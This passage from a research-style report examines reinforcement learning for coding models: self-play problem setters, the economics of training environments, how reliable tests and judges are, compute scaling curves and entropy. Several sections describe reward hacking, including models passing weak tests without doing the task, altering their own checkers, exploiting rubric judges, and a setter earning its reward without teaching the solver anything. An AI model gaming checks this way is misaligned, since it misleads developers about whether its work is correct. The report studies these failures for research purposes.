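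The reinforcement learning stage is closer to self-improvement because the student learned from its own attempts, though other models wrote the problems and tests. This stage added 2.6 points for the 7B model and 3.3 for a 14B model.

With the number of training examples fixed at 64,000, new problems helped more than new solutions to old ones. One solution to each of 64,000 problems worked better than four solutions to each of 16,000, which worked better than eight solutions to each of 8,000. This finding may carry over to stronger models, and it fits the small gains from repeated rounds on a fixed set of problems.

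### One model that sets problems and solves them

In self-play, the model being trained also makes the problems, so the problems can change as the model improves. Absolute Zero trains one model to propose coding tasks that help it learn and to solve them. R-Zero trains a challenger and a solver together on reasoning in several fields. Both use almost no outside data, which Wei and colleagues see as a weakness. They point out that a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python but would miss most of what real codebases contain.

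Their own system, Self-play SWE-RL, therefore starts from real projects. It receives each project with the supporting software installed, but not the location of the tests or a description of any faults.

1. In the setter role, the model explores the project, works out how to run the tests, and breaks the code by deleting large parts or reversing past changes. It then removes or weakens the tests that would expose the fault.
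2. Automatic checks confirm that tests passed before the change, that enough of them fail after it, and that every altered file contributes to the fault.
3. In the solver role, the same model sees the broken project and the missing tests, and usually makes eight attempts at a repair.
4. Some failed repairs become new tasks, because they leave the code broken in a different way.
5. The results from both roles update the same model.

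A repair earns +1 if all tests pass and −1 otherwise. If $s$ is the share of successful repairs, the setter's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the fault fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The setter earns a reward of 0.775 for a fault that the solver repairs in one of eight attempts, and 0.1 for one that it repairs in four. The setter's average reward is highest when the solver's true chance of repairing a fault is about 20% per attempt. Harder faults would earn the setter more when the solver succeeds, but all eight attempts would fail too often.

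People still choose the projects and tell the setter what kinds of faults to make. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the setter tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less from them.

Self-play improved a 32B Meta model that had not yet had reinforcement learning by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked repair tasks, and by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout the run, it also beat reinforcement learning that used human-written fault descriptions and tests. But the run lasted only 150 updates, which is too short to show when the gains would have run out.

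In this study, at least, a steady supply of new faults mattered more than rewarding the setter for the right difficulty. Training only on faults left over from earlier self-play runs worked less well than continuing to make new ones. But when the researchers rewarded the setter for any valid fault, regardless of the solve rate, the results barely changed. They suspect that the setter can learn too little from a single noisy number about what makes a fault hard.

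Liang and colleagues got much less from their own implementation of the same method. After a warm-up and two rounds, the 30B Qwen model went from 27.7% to 29.1% on SWE-bench Pro, with a spread of 1.3 points between evaluation runs. The model's developers had already trained it extensively on software engineering, so it may have had fewer easy gains left. The rerun also used only 101 source issues, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall came from the stronger starting point.

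The SWE-growth method adds a teacher. When the student fails all four attempts at a repair and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student trains on the teacher's successful repairs. The student then tries again, and tasks where it succeeds on only some attempts are used for reinforcement learning if the teacher still does better on them. The setter earns a reward for faults that are useful at either stage.

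This raised the SWE-bench Pro score to 31.7% after two rounds. When the researchers kept training until progress on a separate set of tasks levelled off, the score reached 32.0% with 101 source issues, 32.6% with 400 and 33.3% with 1,000. Using about ten times as many issues therefore added 1.3 points, and the student stayed below its teacher's 38.5%. TerminalBench scores for the same three runs were 17.5%, 17.7% and 16.1%, so more software issues did not reliably improve command-line work.

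The teacher may not have to be stronger than the student overall. In another test, the researchers used a 9B teacher that solved 192 of 688 benchmark tasks, while the student solved 195. After training, the student solved 208, a rise of only about two percentage points. These included 25 tasks that neither model had solved before, though some of those must be luck, because coding agents' results vary from run to run. If the result holds up, frontier developers could have models with different strengths teach one another even when none is clearly the best.

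### When the setter stops being useful

A Go player can win more often only by playing better, but a problem-setter can earn its full reward without teaching the solver anything, as Wei and colleagues show in an analysis of their own system. Suppose the setter hides code that makes the program fail at random 80% of the time, then scrambles the rest of the project so thoroughly that the solver can't find it. The solve rate stays at 20%, which is close to ideal under the reward formula, but the solver has no skill to learn.

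A less extreme setter could stick to one narrow type of problem. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the setter can keep adding digits. The difficulty always looks right, but the solver learns nothing about other kinds of problem and eventually stops improving even at this one. Wei and colleagues therefore advise limiting their own kind of self-play by basing problems on many real projects and stopping the setter from straying far from its original instructions.

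*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) argues that earlier self-play systems plateaued because, over long runs, the problem setter learned to earn rewards with artificially complicated problems. To prevent this, the same model that sets and solves the problems also acts as a guide, scoring each new problem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to a set of unsolved target problems.

The researchers tested this on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In fewer than 80 rounds, the guided system passed the plateau of their best ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, a 7B model solved more problems than a 671B model given four attempts at each problem. None of the programming experiments here shows gains over so many rounds. But Lean's checking is much stricter than most software tests, and the guide needed target problems, so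 the result may not carry over fully to programming.

The training system also has to check the problems themselves. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments in which one role writes a short Python function and an input, and the other predicts what the function will print. A check that runs the code normally decides which problems enter training. When the researchers removed this check, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward scheme they tried.

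A model can run out of things to learn even from valid problems. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), further training then behaves like self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate itself. A training loop can therefore keep producing problems and updating the model long after useful learning has stopped.

### What environments cost, and who can build them

Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that more than 35 companies had sprung up to sell environments to AI developers. A copy of a commercial website for training agents often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of them, which implies it spent at least several million dollars on them. Demand was highest for coding environments. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers were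 even acquiring failed start-ups to get their private code.

By one estimate, Surge, a large supplier of human-made training data, was earning close to $1 billion a year. That figure covers many kinds of expert work, so it shows the scale of the wider market rather than what developers spent on coding environments.

Developers can spread these costs over several models by reusing each website copy they buy. But the tasks on it become less useful as models solve them more often, and harder tasks can take more attempts to train on.

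Those who expect the supply of new problems to keep up argue that better models will build better and longer tasks. This has some support. SWE-rebench already uses a model to write the installation instructions for each task, and Self-play SWE-RL needs no human-written tasks once it has a project to work on. A more capable model should be able to set up larger projects and break them in more complicated ways. But no one has tested whether the strongest model can make valid tasks that it finds hard, in enough variety to keep learning from them. The plateaus in SWE-growth are a reason not to assume it can, but they come from a 30B model and at most 1,000 source issues.

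In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expected environments to improve and to matter a good deal. He disagreed with people who expected much better environments to cause a jump in AI capabilities soon, because he thought similar improvements had already driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He saw a steady trend as the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which looks exceptional to the people working on it, so progress would fall below the trend without further advances.

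Greenblatt considered the objection, among others, that companies had only just begun to take environment quality seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. He replied that the extra effort would be diverted from other work that was nearly as valuable. His reply depends on companies already dividing their effort fairly well. If few people can test new approaches, a neglected one could be worth far more than the work it displaces. Greenblatt allowed for that possibility but saw little public evidence for it.

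Another objection was that companies had been making mistakes in their training runs and would soon stop. He answered that companies will probably always make such mistakes, because they keep moving to larger scales and new clusters. Even if fixing the mistakes quadrupled effective compute, that would equal only about half a year of progress.

He also calculated that a company spending $1 billion on environments, about a twentieth of a large AI developer's budget at the time, could buy 10 million at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He estimated that the compute to train on one hard software task cost $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each, so it would be reasonable to spend a similar amount on building the task. On these figures, cost alone was unlikely to stop the supply of environments from growing for some time, although hiring and organising enough skilled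 people could still slow it.

Greenblatt's argument is about whether progress will be faster than its trend. It is compatible with diminishing returns from each new environment, because he thinks exponential growth in effort has helped keep progress on trend.

The most important objection here is that AI systems might soon build high-quality environments themselves. A reader of the essay asked why Greenblatt had not given this route to self-improvement more weight in his estimate. Greenblatt had accepted that it could make progress faster than exponential, but he saw no reason to expect a sudden threshold, because models would help people build mediocre environments well before they could build good ones alone. He guessed that to build good ones mostly alone, a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks with at least 80% reliability. In 2025, he expected models to reach that level in about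 three years.

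## How far automatic checking can be trusted

A model can learn from a training environment only what the environment's verifier checks. Passing a test suite shows only that a program gave the expected results on the tested inputs. If no test for the meeting-rooms function includes a meeting that starts exactly when another ends, a program that wrongly treats these meetings as a clash will pass, and training will make the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

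### What passing tests leave out

Code that passes its tests can have problems besides mishandling untested inputs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI agents (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that the projects had merged. Their reasons ranged from poor style to breaking other code and failing to fix the problem at all. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

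Some faults don't affect what a program does today, so no test of its output can find them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which every warning a program prints has to go through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first lines will go to the new place.

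Ordinary tests easily miss security flaws because they mostly check that legitimate requests succeed. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a patch in one training set that passed its tests even though it removed security checks from a login service.

Tests can also misrepresent the request. The person who writes them has often seen the finished fix, while the model sees only a description of the problem. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 training tasks that had passed the usual validation. In 1,233 of them, the tests required behaviour that the description never mentioned, so a model could understand the request perfectly and still fail.

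### The arithmetic of a faulty check

Suppose that correct programs always pass and that a share $f$ of wrong ones pass too. If the model's solve rate is $p$, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

| Solve rate | Correct if 5% of wrong programs pass | Correct if 1% pass | Correct if 0.1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 25% | 87% | 97% | almost 100% |
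| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The check is equally good in every row, but a larger share of the solutions it accepts are wrong on hard problems because the model writes more wrong programs there. The hardest problems, where a strong model has most to learn, therefore give the least reliable data. To keep 90% of accepted solutions correct, a check can accept at most about 0.6% of wrong programs at a solve rate of 5%, but only 0.06% at a solve rate of 0.5%.

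Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because a wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one. The bottom row of the table shows that if 5% of wrong programs pass, eight attempts at a problem the model can't solve at all will include at least one pass 34% of the time. The problem then looks hard but learnable, which is what the difficulty filters in the previous section select for. Developers can reduce the damage by choosing problems that the model solves about a quarter of the time, if they can find enough of them.

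A false-acceptance rate of 5% is realistic for a thin test suite. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. It reports that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accept about 15% of the programs that a much larger suite rejects. On inspection, only about half of the disputed programs are wrong, so the larger suite makes mistakes too.

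Rajan measured how much wrong code is in real training data by running accepted patches beside the reference fix and having a model judge the differences. Wrong fixes made up 6.9% of 873 patches in the data behind one open coding agent, 5.4% of 485 in a second training set and 2.3% of 384 in a third. These sets are fairly clean overall, though going by the formula, errors are probably more common among their hardest tasks. No person reviewed the model's judgments, and the comparisons could have missed some errors.

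### Better tests, more tests and looser thresholds

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, studied how the design of tests affects a model trained on the solutions that pass them. DeepSeek-V3 wrote programming problems, solutions and tests. For each main comparison, the researchers selected 70,000 of these solutions, added 70,000 public contest examples and a little non-programming data, and fine-tuned a 7B base model from the AI company Cohere. They repeated each run with three random seeds and averaged the scores over six programming benchmarks.

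They compared three kinds of test:

- **Minimal:** the test writer saw only the problem.
- **Structured:** it also saw a candidate solution and the minimal tests, and had to cover the cases they missed.
- **Contrastive:** it saw several candidate solutions and had to write tests that at least one of them failed.

Structured tests raised the trained model's first-attempt score by about 3 points over minimal ones, and contrastive tests added about 1 more.

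Adding tests of the same kind soon stopped helping. Using two tests per problem instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but a third and fourth test lowered it, probably because some tests check for the wrong answer. If each test has a 10% chance of being wrong, all four are right for 66% of problems. If the chance is 30%, as it might be on harder problems, all four are right for only 24%. Gureja and colleagues found that stricter filtering removed a disproportionate share of hard problems. That hurts training, because in another comparison a training set weighted towards hard problems beat one weighted towards easy problems by 6 points.

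For the same reason, training on solutions that passed at least 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than training only on solutions that passed all of them. The researchers reported gains of 2 to 4 points from using looser thresholds or a model as the judge. But looser thresholds need good tests. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% raised the score by about 1 point with structured tests and lowered it by half a point with minimal ones.

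Correctness still mattered. When the researchers held the problems fixed, models trained on solutions that passed most tests scored 3 points higher than models trained on solutions that failed nearly all of them.

Human experts then reviewed the minimal tests for 300 solutions. They rated only 21% of the test sets correct and complete, and 54% correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that had failed the model-written tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. The false-acceptance formula assumes that correct programs always pass, so it doesn't account for this loss of good data.

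Gureja and colleagues call the resulting limit a "verification ceiling". Their experiment supports it for a small student model fine-tuned to learn from one fixed teacher model. They did not use reinforcement learning, and they did not test how far the ceiling rises when the model that writes the tests improves.

### Learning to pass without doing the task

A check's errors do the most damage when the model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study they cite, a 7B Qwen model still reached 72% on a maths test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. In another, on simple arithmetic tasks, researchers rigged the check to accept any answer containing a particular word. The model learned to use the word, and its true success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6%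 under an unrigged check.

This is called reward hacking. It doesn't require intent to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour the check accepts. Gupta and Joshi also report that a model that can alter its own checker learns to hack it most readily when legitimate rewards are scarce. On hard problems, therefore, more of the accepted solutions are wrong, and the model has fewer correct ones to learn from.

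Passing the visible tests can be weaker evidence that a program works when the program is large. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. For a database, the visible tests checked filtering, joining and grouping separately, and the hidden ones combined them in a single query. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were often much lower. In the worse runs (the 90th percentile), the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

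Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. Some of it is probably ordinary failure, since an agent can build features that don't work together without trying to cheat. The distinction matters less for training, because the visible tests would reward both. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some.

Liu and colleagues tested how weak tests affect measured gains. They found that nearly a third of their 17,861 tasks gave full reward to a plausible but wrong patch. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 of these tasks, then trained a 4B Qwen model once with the old tests and once with the new ones. After 250 updates, the model trained with the old tests appeared to solve 40.9% of the tasks in all eight attempts, compared with 29.0% for the model trained with the new tests. But the model trained with the new tests did better on SWE-bench Verified, scoring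 59.1% after 200 updates, while the other never scored above 55.5% in 350 updates.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5B model on 250 MBPP exercises, using either the original three or so tests per exercise or a suite of about a hundred. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely affected performance on unseen exercises, where the two versions of the model differed by 0.2 points. Wrong programs often passed the tests from the start, and this didn't become more common during training, which suggests that the model kept making mistakes it already made rather than learning to exploit the tests.

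The two results may be compatible. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with weak tests, and a model has more ways to pass without solving the task when it repairs a large project than when it writes a short function. Zhang's experiment had five runs per version and a plan fixed in advance, while most comparisons by Liu and colleagues rest on one run. But in both cases the training score overstated what the model had learned, so a developer who watched only that score could mistake skill at passing tests for skill at programming.

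### Tests, rubrics and judgements from models

If models could write good tests, the checks might improve along with the models they train. But models still make many mistakes when they write tests unsupervised. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to catch known wrong patches, 65 of 105 also rejected the correct fix. A model judge then assessed whether the tests would catch the wrong patches. Of the 61 approvals that could be checked by running the code, 31 were right.

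The results were far better when researchers ran the code to decide which tests to keep. Rajan kept a new test only if the correct fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it, and obtained a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set. Liu and colleagues, who also required the reference fix to pass, repaired 92% of the weak suites they had identified. Both methods need a correct solution to compare against, which doesn't exist for a problem nobody has solved. SWE-smith creates problems by breaking working code, so the original code automatically serves as the correct solution.

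Developers can also train the test writer. *RM -RF* (2026) describes a system called UTRL, in which one model learns to write tests that catch bugs in another model's code, while the second model learns to write code that passes them. A small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. *EvolveCoder* (2026) reports steadier training and consistent gains from repeatedly revising the tests to expose faults in the model's own solutions.

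Running code is not enough to judge its readability or design, so developers use model judges, often with a rubric (a list of criteria to score against). *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes an agent that explores a project before writing a rubric for it. The resulting scores agreed well with human-written tests and exposed some failures that the tests missed. The study used the scores to choose among finished patches and left training on the scores to future work.

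Training against a rubric is riskier, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers medicine and science, reports large gains in weak judges' scores that stronger judges' scores did not confirm. Better judges reduced the problem but couldn't make up for a rubric that left out something important. Good rubrics also take a lot of work. Project maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. Lu and colleagues explain that a test can be improved by looking for wrong solutions it accepts, whereas a rubric also has to rank several working solutions correctly.

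A judge can even catch a smaller share of errors as the model it checks gets better. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weak models' wrong answers often contain contradictions that make the errors easy to spot, while strong models' wrong answers follow consistently from an early mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. If each model solved half its problems and the judge approved every correct answer, the share of approved answers that were correct would drop from 76% for the weak model to 55% for the strong one, only slightly above the 50% expected with no check.

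Incorrect patches can also pass tests. Rajan asked two models to find patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches that behaved differently from the correct fix for 22% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 58%. Both had seen part of the correct fix, which a model in training wouldn't see, but the comparison shows that tests strong enough for one model may be too weak for a newer one.

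### Proof checkers and ordinary software

A proof checker such as Lean avoids most of these problems. Because it checks every step, a model can't improve its chances by making a bad proof more persuasive. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes a sound proof checker, whose reliability doesn't depend on how hard the proof's author has searched for a way past it, from a learned judge, whose reliability often does.

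The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant. An audit of five collections of formal problems, cited by Gupta and Joshi, reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true, statements that could not be proved and loopholes in the software around the checker. Still, a famous conjecture is usually a short statement, and once experts have checked it, any number of attempts to prove it can rely on that check.

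Developers can also prove that a program meets a specification. In Dafny, a programming language built for this, the programmer writes down what must be true before and after each piece of code runs, and software tries to prove that the code meets those conditions. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that code can satisfy a specification that is too weak to capture what the programmer wanted. For example, if the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

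Sorting is one of the easiest programming tasks to specify. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that even a simple function can need more lines of formal conditions than of working code. Much of the work of building a booking website or a tool for accountants is finding out what people want, and they may not know until they've tried a version. A proof checker can't determine what they want, so rapid gains in formal mathematics are only partial evidence about programming in general.

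### Whether checking limits progress or gets cheaper

One argument that checking will limit gains in programming rests on the formula. As models improve, the problems they can still learn from get harder, so checks have to become stricter just to keep the data as clean as before. The remaining errors also become subtler, and the programs grow too long for anyone to read.

But stronger models also make checks cheaper to build and repair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that flaws in coding tests have recently become easier to detect because models have improved. Rajan's audit of the third training set cost $2.51. A checker also has advantages over the model it checks. It can have access to the correct fix, run the code as often as needed, and use far more computation on a task than the model uses on one attempt.

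The evidence so far supports the optimists where a correct solution already exists, since models combined with code execution repaired about nine in ten of the faults in both repair studies. The evidence is much weaker for new problems at the limit of what the strongest models can do. Liu and colleagues used a 27B model to audit tasks for 4B and 9B student models, but a frontier developer has no larger model to use. If checking does limit progress, it should slow some kinds of programming before others. It is easy to check a faster database against the old version's output and running time, but hard to check whether other developers will be able to maintain a design for ten years.

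## What more reinforcement learning compute buys

A developer with plenty of problems and reliable checks still has to decide how long to train. Adding compute while keeping the model, problems and method the same shows how soon the score stops improving, and to what extent further progress depends on changing the training loop.

### The S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to measure this. In most of their runs, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on maths problems. They held back 1,000 problems, had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 updates, and fitted the average solve rate to this curve:

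$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $R_0$ is the score at the start. The ceiling $A$ is the score the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and the steepness $B$ sets how sharply the score rises around that point. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and a steepness of 1. It scores 40% at the midpoint. Ten times that compute adds about 16 points, bringing the score to 56.4%, and another tenfold increase adds about 3 points, bringing it to 59.6%.

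The largest run on the 8B model took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted that performance would level off at 64.5%, and the second half followed the curve closely. Under this fixed method, even tenfold increases in compute therefore brought diminishing gains.

Some changes to the method raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision lifted the estimated ceiling of an ordinary recipe from 52% to 61%. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities, and the extra precision shrinks the mismatch. Changing the formula that turns rewards into updates also had a large effect. Larger batches of problems and longer answers slowed early progress but led to higher ceilings. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement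 learning compute. Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

These effects are not additive. When the researchers combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling. The precision fix no longer made much difference for the 8B model, though it still helped Scout.

The held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes the curves smoother than a developer should expect on other problems. Runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while they were still improving on the held-back problems. One run that mixed maths and code did follow the predicted curves in both subjects.

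### Why early results can't reveal the ceiling

If the starting score is zero and the steepness is 1, the curve simplifies to $R = A/(1 + M/C)$. The table compares a method with a 70% ceiling to one with a 90% ceiling.

| Compute | $A = 0.70$, $M = 1$ | $A = 0.90$, $M = 1.286$ | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14.0% | 14.6% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 35.0% | 39.4% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 56.0% | 68.1% | 12.1 |
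| 16 | 65.9% | 83.3% | 17.4 |

When compute is small, the score is roughly $(A/M) \times C$, and $A/M$, the ratio of the ceiling to the midpoint, is 0.70 for both methods. We can therefore estimate this ratio from early results, but we can learn almost nothing about the ceiling or the midpoint alone. On a test of 1,000 problems with one attempt at each, a score near 14% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is larger than the difference between the two methods at that stage.

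The prediction for the 100,000-hour run worked because the first half already included much of the bend in the curve. Even so, the predicted ceiling depended on the type of curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours and got a ceiling of 100%. When they left out the results before 5,000 hours, the ceiling fell to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% in both cases.

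Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran into the same limit with small models trained to play chess. Most of their runs ended well before the curve flattened, so they fitted a log-linear law, the equal-steps pattern from the first section. The middle of an S-shaped curve looks very much like this pattern. Steady log-linear gains therefore show that a run had not yet reached the point where its curve bends, but not where that point is.

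### Larger models and programming agents

Two large developers have reported log-linear gains. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes smooth improvement with more training steps, including on tasks the model had not seen in training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear gains over many thousands of updates for a model with a trillion parameters, of which about 35 billion are active at a time. The paper also includes a curve for a programming agent on SWE-bench Verified.

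During its longest run, on science, maths and contest programming, Microsoft AI switched to newer base models, improved its training software, and raised the maximum answer length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). When a run crashed or a better base model arrived, the company fine-tuned a base model on successful attempts from the earlier training and continued from there. The steady improvement therefore shows what a developer can achieve by repeatedly changing its method, not what a fixed method would achieve. The programming agent also had an unusually large supply of training tasks. The company built 265,617 repair tasks from 94,044 software projects, more than ten times the number of GitHub tasks that DeepSeek used for V3.2.

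In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment, keeping the method fixed, to see whether gains would level off. They trained a 14B Qwen model once on maths alone and once on maths plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 updates, where the two were often nearly indistinguishable, and then trained to 350 updates, using almost twice the compute. The maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run began to level off, and the S-shaped curve predicted its average score better. Predictions for programming and planning tests were less reliable than those for maths. With one run per mixture, it is hard to say whether the added problems caused the levelling off.

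Extra compute can also pay for different things. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on models of 4B to 14B parameters and varied three quantities separately: the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the number of attempts at each task. They count an environment, with its tools and verifier, separately from the tasks set in it. Their measure of loss is the negative logarithm of the success rate, and they fitted

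$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where $D$ is the quantity that varies and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large $D$ becomes. The table gives their exponents for an 8B model on software engineering, along with what those exponents imply for a doubling.

| What doubles | Exponent $\alpha$ | Share of removable loss eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.39 | 24% |
| Tasks | 0.24 | 15% |
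| Attempts at each task | 0.10 | 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, subject and training method tested. Most of the benefit of new environments came from new software projects, apps or websites. Changing the tools or test format in an existing one helped less. Adding tasks to a small set of environments achieved little. In another comparison, two runs with the same compute but different mixes of data ended 14 percentage points apart.

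Training for longer on a fixed set of problems mostly adds attempts at each task, which is the least productive of the three. Khatri and colleagues defined their curve for a fixed model and fixed training data, and their longer runs went through the same problems several times. The flattening they measured may therefore reflect this repetition more than reinforcement learning in general.

### Loss of variety

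Reinforcement learning can also stall because the model stops trying different things. Researchers measure its variety by entropy. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to each possible next token, the entropy at that point is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

A model that is evenly split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. If it gives one of them a 99% probability, the entropy falls to 0.06. At zero entropy, all its attempts at a problem are identical, so training has no differences between them to learn from.

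Cui and colleagues, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), found that entropy dropped sharply early in training unless developers acted to preserve it. Scores rose as it fell, in a pattern that fitted

$$R = -a e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and set-up. The score can't exceed $b - a$, which it reaches when the entropy is zero. Suppose $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.7. At an entropy of 0.69 the model scores 50%, at 0.3 it scores 56.5%, and its ceiling is 60%. On this account the model pays for higher scores with variety, and progress ends when it has none left. The formula also offers a way to estimate the ceiling early, which scores alone can't provide, but it describes runs in which nobody intervenes.

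Developers can help keep a model's output varied by adjusting how much each update can change it. Training methods of this kind usually limit how much one update can multiply a token's probability. If the limit is 1.2, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so rare alternatives gain probability slowly even when they work. Microsoft AI automatically loosens the limit when entropy, a measure of variety, falls below a target of 0.3, so that rare tokens can gain faster, and tightens it when entropy rises above the target. This worked better than adding a reward for variety.

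The company also found that when it restarted a run, fine-tuning on attempts from several strong late versions of the model led to better results than using attempts from the final version alone, possibly because the attempts were more varied. Remedies like these can prolong a run, but they can't make up for a shortage of problems worth exploring.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, its gains should end once the model is reliable. The best-known case for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025), which compared models before and after training by pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the base models caught up or overtook them when $k$ was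 large. This suggested that the base models could already solve the problems, only less often.

Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5B model for about 2,000 updates on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using several measures to keep training stable and the model's outputs varied. They reported that the trained model used solution strategies the base model had not shown and solved a wider range of problems.

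An invented example shows how both results can occur. Suppose half of a test's problems are fairly easy for the model and half are hard, and training changes the solve rates as follows.

| Problems | Solve rate before | Solve rate after | Pass@1,024 before | Pass@1,024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 60% | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Harder half | 1% | 0.1% | almost 100% | 64% |
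| All | 30.5% | 45% | almost 100% | 82% |

The model has become much better on a single attempt and worse over 1,024 attempts, although it can still solve each problem occasionally. Conversely, if training raised the solve rate on the harder half from 0.01% to 1%, pass@1,024 on those problems would rise from 10% to almost 100%. At large $k$, pass@$k$ depends mainly on problems with a solve rate near $1/k$, so small changes in these low solve rates can raise or lower it a lot.

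Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in models of 12B and 14B parameters. Training usually raised the first-attempt score and lowered pass@1,024, especially in maths. But on a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved, training on maths raised the model's first-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contest problems, maths training and mixed training moved pass@1,024 in opposite directions. Whether training widens the range of problems a model can solve therefore depends on the starting model, the training problems and the test.

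They also compared the methods the Qwen model used before and after maths training, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions in a text, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is faster. The base model may already have been able to use these methods, because a method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

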